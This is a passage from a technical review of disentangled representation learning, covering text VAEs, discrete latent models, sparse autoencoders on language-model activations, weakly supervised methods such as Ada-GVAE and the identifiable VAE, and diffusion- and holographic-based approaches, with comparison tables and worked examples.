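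This fits how images and text differ, since an object can pass through every intermediate position but a review has no such path from "bland" to "delicious". But the comparison is between individual models, so it does not establish how general the difference is. Bowman and colleagues had found that codes between two sentences decode to grammatical sentences, but that is only weak evidence against holes, because a strong decoder can produce grammatical sentences even when the code contains little information about the content.

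Xu and colleagues' model confines part of the code to a triangle and encourages the training data to fill it. This kept much more of each review at a similar accuracy, which supports their explanation. However, the model is not a general solution because it needed pretrained word vectors. When an LSTM read the raw text instead, every review collapsed to one corner of the triangle. The researchers also used 20 labelled reviews to identify which corner meant "positive".

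### Discrete latent variables and later work

Mercatali and Freitas (2021) argue in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* that Gaussian latent variables are unsuitable for text because most of its factors are discrete. Their model, DCTC, gives each latent variable a fixed number of possible values and penalises total correlation. They tested it on dSentences, which has nine labelled factors such as tense and negation, and on Yelp reviews, from which they extracted five factors with a grammar tool. The last column counts the dSentences factors that changed alone when a single latent variable was varied.

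| Model | Latent variables | MIG, dSentences | MIG, Yelp | Factors separated, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Continuous | 0.32 | 0.30 | 4 |
| β-TCVAE | Continuous | 0.27 | 0.29 | 6 |
| FactorVAE | Continuous | 0.18 | 0.27 | 7 |
| VQ-VAE | Discrete | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2 |
| DCTC | Discrete | 0.43 | 0.49 | 8 |

These continuous models partly succeeded. The β-VAE's MIG is higher than the 0.24 reported for dSprites, but the comparison is misleading because most of these grammatical factors have only two or three values. A binary factor has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so a latent variable can score well on it with very little information. Ranking the three continuous models by MIG also gives the opposite order from ranking them by their traversals. Changing the β-VAE's tense variable also changed "attend the party" to "sign the paper".

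The VQ-VAE's results show that discrete latent variables alone were not enough to disentangle text. DCTC also had an advantage over the continuous models, because Mercatali and Freitas gave it the number of factors and the number of values each could take. The results support matching the latent variables to the data's structure, but they do not show that a model can discover that structure by itself.

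*Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) questions whether disentanglement scores are suitable for sentences. In text VAEs, several latent variables together determine each semantic role, such as who performs an action, so measuring one variable at a time is unreliable.

Unsupervised disentanglement remains a small part of research on text. A 2023 thesis, *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, observed that most work relied on labels or on adversarial or information-theoretic objectives. In *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) used rule labels to separate reasoning rules into clusters. Even with a modern language model as the decoder, they needed a repeating annealing schedule and a minimum KL value to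 prevent collapse. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) adds a separate encoder for syntax.

*TextLDM* (2026) shows that preserving information is no longer the main difficulty. Its text VAEs reconstruct their input almost perfectly and provide codes for a diffusion model, which generates new text by gradually removing noise. Aligning the encoder with a pretrained language model greatly improved the generated text, but making the VAE larger did not consistently help. How the latent space is organised therefore matters even when almost no information is lost, although these tests measured text quality, not disentanglement.

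### Which parts of the theory carry over

Allen's blog post *Disentangling Disentanglement* names discrete data such as text as an open question, because the theory assumes continuous data. Some of it carries over anyway. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues does, since relabelling the latent variables works whatever the decoder produces. So does the first step of Allen's argument, because the probability of a sentence changes smoothly with the code even though the words do not. The best Gaussian posterior still satisfies

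Σ⁻¹ = I − (1/β) · E[ second derivatives of log p(x|z) ]

A text decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities p. For one position in the sentence, the negative second derivatives are

Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J − Σₖ (xₖ − pₖ)Hₖ

Here J contains the derivatives of the scores, xₖ is 1 for the word that occurs and 0 for the others, and Hₖ contains the second derivatives of word k's score. The total for the sentence is the sum over all positions. A diagonal posterior therefore still favours latent variables with orthogonal effects, but these are effects on the predicted word probabilities instead of pixels.

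Because of the weighting by p, a word contributes little to the preference for particular axes when earlier words already reveal the factor it depends on. With two possible words, the weight is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if past and present tense are equally likely. If the sentence began with "yesterday" and the past tense has a probability of 0.99, the weight is about 0.01. The verb then contributes almost nothing, even though its form depends on tense.

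The second step, from orthogonality to disentanglement, does not directly apply to text. Allen defines disentanglement by how the density of noise-free images factorises along a smooth surface, and sentences have no such surface. The decoder's word probabilities form one, but the data contain only words, not their probabilities. The identifiability theorems also assume that different codes produce different data, which is false when the decoder's output does not depend on its code.

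*Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice* (2020) relies on the diagonal posterior to disentangle sentences and reports some success, but it also changes the decoder to use attention. Bowman and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow and found no significant gain, but they did not measure disentanglement. None of these studies compared diagonal and full-covariance posteriors on text, as the decisive experiment on dSprites did for images.

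### Why sparse autoencoders seem to succeed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many interpretable features in text without labels, but it solves a different problem. Its input is not the text but the activations of a trained language model, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes at each token. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), and then a reconstruction ĥ = W₂z + b₂

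The function σ makes most entries of z zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the activation space. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, often with an added penalty on active features.

This avoids several of the text VAE's problems. Activations are continuous, and the language model has already learned which words are used in similar ways. The decoder is linear and does not receive the previous words as input, so it must rely on the code. A feature for past tense can be zero where tense does not apply.

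Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have an easier target than standard VAEs. A standard VAE is trained to describe all the data with a few independent latent variables. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, with only a few dozen active at once. These features need not be independent, and several may represent parts of one concept. They could be very useful and still not meet the strict definition of disentanglement.

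Sparsity favours particular axes, as the diagonal posterior does. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two active features instead of one. But this preference does not always determine which features an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features recurred across random seeds.

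Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, with a close match in at most 5 per cent of them. That is more than 8,000 stable features per SAE, compared with the 16 that β-VAEs reproduced on CelebA, though the two studies used different tests. The stable features mattered much more than the unstable ones for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next word.

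The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional subspace. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but found different axes within the subspace on each run, which is the same rotation problem limited to part of the dictionary.

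Estimates of repeatability vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) could uniquely match fewer than 4 per cent of features between seeds. The amount of training data may explain some of the variation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one language model, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with 5 million. Even after 10 billion tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8 per cent of features unstable.

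Repeatable features may still not be the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, despite explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour.

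A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the language model uses it. Repeatability across training seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated interpretability scores could still be high, but few features recurred. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which ordinary logistic regression outperformed classifiers built on SAE features at detecting concepts that researchers could already label.

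## What does supervision add, and can built-in structure replace it?

A small amount of supervision makes VAEs disentangle images much more reliably, without any change to their networks. Newer methods match some of these results without labels by building assumptions about the data into the model, but choosing the right assumptions takes some knowledge of the factors.

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that receive only separate, unlabelled images. Supervision adds observations that can distinguish a disentangled model from an entangled one that fits the images equally well. Factor labels directly give the true factor values for some images. Pairs of images that share some factors show which properties can change while others stay fixed. An auxiliary variable, such as the time or class of each image, shows how the distribution of each factor shifts between groups of images.

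### A few labelled images

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB. They assumed that a researcher had labelled either 100 or 1,000 images with their factor values. A hundred images make up between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of these datasets. They compared two ways of using the labels:

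- **Selection.** Train 36 models without labels, using six settings and six seeds. Then compute a disentanglement score on the labelled images and keep the best model.
- **Training.** Use 90 per cent of the labelled images in the training objective, and the rest to choose between models.

For training, they added a term that assigns each factor to a latent variable. If cᵢ is the value of factor i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, μᵢ is the encoder's mean for latent variable i, and s is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the added loss is

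−Σᵢ [ cᵢ log s(μᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − s(μᵢ)) ]

The loss is lowest when s(μᵢ) = cᵢ, so a rotation that mixes two factors increases it.

Selection worked with 100 labelled images. MIG and DCI scores computed on them generally agreed well with scores computed on 10,000 images, and 1,000 labels brought little improvement. SAP was less reliable with 100 labels because it requires training a classifier for every factor, and 100 images cannot cover all 183 car models in Cars3D.

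Training with the labels usually worked better still. With 100 labels, it produced the best model in 70.5 per cent of trials across datasets and scores. It still did so with less exact labels, in 64.8 per cent of trials when the labels gave only five coarse values per factor and in 67.5 per cent when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random. When the labels covered only two factors, the two approaches did equally well.

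An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones. The models therefore learn much of what they need from the unlabelled images, and may need labels only to choose the axes. Few labels may be enough for this, because a rotation of ten latent variables has 45 adjustable angles and 100 labelled dSprites images provide 500 factor values. Träuble and colleagues similarly needed only 100 labels to separate two correlated factors in a trained model.

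### Labels used only to choose a model

Much research described as unsupervised uses labels to select models. A model may train without labels, but if researchers choose its β, training length or seed by its MIG, the published result depends on labels, as it did in the *L-VAE* experiments. Choosing a run by looking at its latent traversals is also a form of supervision, because the person choosing already knows what "size" and "position" should look like.

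Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state such hidden supervision openly. Label-free rules such as UDR replace it only partly.

Using labels to select a trained model and using them during training provide different evidence about why VAEs fail. If labels identify a disentangled model among those trained without supervision, unsupervised training can reach a good solution with those networks and that data, even if it rarely does. If the model succeeds only when labels are added to training, the networks can represent the factors, but another solution may have scored better on the original objective.

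### How Ada-GVAE learns from pairs

Labelling factors is impractical when nobody can list them, but a researcher may still know that two images have something in common. Neighbouring video frames, for instance, usually show the same objects in the same light. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, developed a method called Ada-GVAE for such pairs. It does not need to know which factors changed or how many. For each pair, training works as follows:

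1. The encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for every latent variable in both images.
2. For each latent variable, the method computes the KL divergence between its two distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest of these divergences, and treats latent variables below the threshold as unchanged.
4. It gives each unchanged latent variable the same distribution in both images, by averaging the two means and the two variances.
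5. The decoder reconstructs both images, and the β-VAE objective is the sum for the two.

After step 4, the unchanged latent variables cannot carry any information about how the images differ, so the others must encode the whole difference.

Suppose two images of the white square differ only in horizontal position, and the encoder's means for horizontal position differ by 0.8. If every latent variable has a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence for horizontal position is 0.8²/(2 × 0.1²), or 32 nats. The table shows the effect of a rotation that mixes horizontal position with width in the first two latent variables. The third encodes vertical position.

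| Code | KL for z₁ | KL for z₂ | KL for z₃ | Threshold | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | 32 | 0 | 0 | 16 | z₂ and z₃ |
| Rotated by 30° | 24 | 8 | 0 | 12 | z₂ and z₃ |
| Rotated by 45° | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 | z₃ only |

Averaging does not harm the disentangled code. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, it erases the part of the movement encoded in z₂, so the reconstructions get worse and training favours undoing the rotation. At 45 degrees both mixed variables stay above the threshold, so the pair does not favour undoing the rotation, although the diagonal posterior still may. A method given the number of changed factors, here exactly one, would average all but one of the latent variables and so penalise this rotation too.

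Locatello and colleagues assume in their identifiability theorem that the number of changed factors is known, that the true generating function is smooth and invertible, and that different pairs share different sets of factors. Under these assumptions, any model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs is disentangled, up to the order and scale of the latent variables. The proof uses overlaps between the sets of shared factors. For example, pairs that share position and colour separate those two factors from size, and pairs that share position and size separate those two from colour. Position is the only factor shared in both groups, so the model must represent it separately. The threshold in Ada-GVAE has no such guarantee, but it gives the right number of changed factors whenever the encoder is already disentangled.

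### Evidence from the same networks and images

The experiments used the same networks, number of latent variables (ten) and training length as the large unsupervised study. The researchers chose Ada-GVAE's settings by reconstruction loss, without labels. The table gives median DCI scores.

| Dataset | β-VAE | Best unsupervised VAE method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.186 | 0.304 | 0.479 |
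| Shapes3D | 0.588 | 0.709 | 0.946 |
| Cars3D | 0.225 | 0.278 | 0.540 |
| SmallNORB | 0.280 | 0.327 | 0.338 |
| MPI3D, photographs | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.401 |

Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images, scored twice as high as the β-VAE on the MPI3D photographs. Both used the same networks and images, so limited capacity cannot be the main reason for the β-VAE's low score. The result does not show whether the β-VAE's objective lacked the necessary information or training failed to find a good solution, because using pairs changes both the objective and the course of training.

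Ada-GVAE usually worked best with β = 1. A high β therefore seems to partly substitute for information that the pairs supply directly, but it also discards detail.

Training on pairs has a smaller advantage by some other measures. On the MPI3D photographs, the median MIG was 0.286 for unsupervised FactorVAE and 0.284 for Ada-GVAE, which was trained on pairs. Ada-GVAE was only competitive with unsupervised models that had been selected using full labels. Its main benefit was that it succeeded reliably without using labels to select models.

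Capacity may still matter on SmallNORB, where the pairs helped least. The researchers note that the objects in SmallNORB and MPI3D are too detailed or too small for VAEs to reconstruct well. Weakly supervised methods based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, did especially well on those two datasets, though under different conditions. Pairs also failed to help on XYSquares, where Ada-GVAE scored poorly until Michlo and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss.

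The researchers made the pairs artificially by taking an image's known factor values, keeping some exactly the same and drawing new values for the rest. In real video, many factors may change slightly between frames. Ada-GVAE did best when only one factor changed, and became more like an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed.

### Pairs with a known shared factor

Other methods require the researcher to know which factor a pair of images shares. In *Gated Variational Autoencoders*, Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2019) divided the latent variables into blocks and trained the model to predict one image of a pair from the other. If the two images share only head pose, gradients pass only through the block reserved for pose. The input's other properties do not help predict the second image, so encoding them in that block does little to reduce the error.

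On dSprites, VAEs with the blocks had better average DCI scores than the same VAEs without them. Vowels and colleagues also used the blocks to separate head pose from expression in images of faces, but they judged that result from latent traversals.

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) warned that even when a model is told which property changed, it can satisfy that supervision without separating all the factors, especially if its code has too many dimensions. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) developed a theory of when weak supervision guarantees disentanglement, and tested it with labels for some of the factors, pairs that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor such as size.

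### How the identifiable VAE uses time or class

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) replaces the VAE's fixed prior p(z) with a learned prior p(z|u). The auxiliary variable u can be a time segment, a class label or almost any other observation recorded with each data point. The latent variables must be independent given u, but their means and variances can change with u.

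An example with two latent variables and two time segments of equal length shows why this rules out rotations. The variances are 4 and 1 in the first segment, and 1 and 4 in the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the variables have a correlation of 0.6 in the first segment and −0.6 in the second. These correlations cancel over the whole dataset, but the model requires the variables to be independent within each segment, so the rotated code does not fit.

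One segment would not be enough, because a model could rescale the two latent variables to have equal variances and then rotate them without creating a correlation. No single rescaling equalizes the variances in both segments, because one variance rises from the first segment to the second while the other falls.

The theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of u, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of properties of each distribution that depend on u. Five latent variables whose means and variances both change therefore require at least 11 groups. The groups must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, and different codes must produce different data.

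Changing only the means of Gaussian latent variables does not rule out rotations. If the variances are equal, the rotated latent variables remain independent within every group, and a learned prior can fit the rotated means. A class label that only moves the centre of each cluster may therefore leave the axes undetermined.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the identifiable VAE on artificial time series with 40 segments of 1,000 points, in which a neural network mixed five sources into five measurements. The model's latent variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. A standard VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources, although their networks were the same except that they did not use the segment label. The missing label, rather than limited network capacity, therefore best explains their failure on these data, which were much simpler than images.

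The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete data. The researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, so the theorem does not cover text. Their experiments still suggest that the factors may be recoverable from discrete data.

### Diffusion models and rules for recombining images

Several newer methods replace the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model. *DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a pretrained diffusion model, which at each step computes a gradient that moves a noisy image towards a more likely one. DisDiff learns, without factor labels, to split this gradient into parts, each controlled by the representation of one factor. This assumes that the factors contribute separably to the gradient.

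Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, used a rule for recombining images instead. Their model encodes each image as several latent vectors. For properties such as colour and size, it makes a new code by taking each vector from one of two images, always keeping the vector in its original position. Two losses then train the encoder:

- The decoded mixture should look realistic to a second diffusion model, which the researchers trained on the same dataset.
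- Encoding the mixture again should return the code that produced it.

Suppose a square's horizontal position and width are each scaled to range from −1 to 1. A code rotated by 45 degrees has the latent variables (position + width)/√2 and (position − width)/√2. Combining the first variable from an image with values (1, 1) and the second variable from an image with values (1, −1) gives a position of 2 and a width of 0. The position is outside its range, so the mixture looks unrealistic. A disentangled code avoids this, as long as every combination of factor values is possible.

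Objects need a different rule because a scene can contain any selection of them. The model may therefore combine any of the vectors from the two images, regardless of position. To separate overall artistic style from the objects, the researchers reserved one vector for style and applied the object rule to the rest.

Jung and colleagues measured success on properties against known factors, using 64-by-64-pixel images. Each score is a mean over ten runs.

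| Method | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI | Cars3D, DCI | MPI3D, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.873 | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| DisDiff | 0.902 | 0.723 | 0.232 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| Compositional rule | 0.975 | 0.837 | 0.365 | 0.708 | 0.458 |

Chi and colleagues' flow-matching method has since scored higher on rendered MPI3D images.

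A stronger decoder alone does not explain the gains over the VAEs. Jung and colleagues removed parts of their method and retested it on Shapes3D.

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.492 | 0.175 |
| With the realism loss | 0.597 | 0.224 |
| With the consistency loss | 0.769 | 0.597 |
| With both losses | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| With both losses, but the rule for objects | 0.634 | 0.127 |

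The version trained only on reconstruction had a far lower DCI than the VAEs, even though it still had the diffusion decoder. Using the wrong recombination rule was even worse than using none. The rule therefore supplies essential information about the data, even though it doesn't label any image. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the types of factor are known in advance and that they offer no guarantee of disentanglement.

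They also tested the method on CLEVR, which contains rendered scenes of several simple objects, and on versions with textures or artistic styles. When the model replaced one image's style vector with another's, a classifier recognised the intended style in 96.5 per cent of the results, compared with 12.2 per cent for the best competing method. The researchers measured how well the vectors predicted each object's shape, colour and position, but judged the replacement of single objects by eye. These scenes are closer to photographs than dSprites is because they contain several interchangeable objects, but a program still generated them from a short list of properties.

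### Binding values to fixed symbols

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, assume that an image consists of a fixed number of properties, each with one of a limited set of values. A holographic reduced representation stores such a list in a single vector:

z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + s₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + sₘ ⊗ vₘ

Each sᵢ is a fixed random vector that acts as a symbol for one property, and vᵢ is that property's value. Binding, written ⊗, is circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length. Binding z with an approximate inverse of sᵢ recovers vᵢ plus noise from the other pairs. In each component, the noise is about m times as strong as the signal, so a small network cleans up the result. The model then replaces the cleaned-up vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of values, binds all the values to their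 symbols again and decodes the sum.

The researchers compared this model with four others with the same encoder and decoder design. VQ-VAE and QLAE also restrict their codes to learned discrete values but do not use binding. The table gives average DCI and modularity scores over Shapes3D, Falcor3D, Isaac3D and the MPI3D version with real-world objects, with five seeds per dataset.

| Model | Latent values | DCI | Modularity |
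|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Continuous | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| β-TCVAE | Continuous | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| VQ-VAE | Discrete | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| QLAE | Discrete | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Holographic model | Discrete | 0.67 | 0.68 |

On the MPI3D images alone, the holographic model's DCI was 0.55 and the β-VAE's was 0.29. Most of the improvement in DCI seems to come from discrete values, since VQ-VAE achieves nearly as much without binding. Discrete values suit benchmarks like Shapes3D, whose factors take only a few settings each. This advantage may not carry over to a photograph of a street, which has many factors that vary continuously.

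Velasquez Olivera and colleagues prove that, when the vectors are long, the values recovered for different symbols are approximately independent given the image. Independence alone does not guarantee disentanglement. The researchers call their explanation partial and leave a connection to identifiability for future work.

Setting up the model also requires some knowledge of the factors. The researchers gave every model 1.5 times as many latent variables as there were factors, and chose one setting for each model and dataset by its performance over two seeds. Training used no labels, but measuring that performance did. They also swapped latent values between images and judged by eye that a swap usually changed only one property. These swaps show the model at its best, because they came from the run with the highest modularity score.
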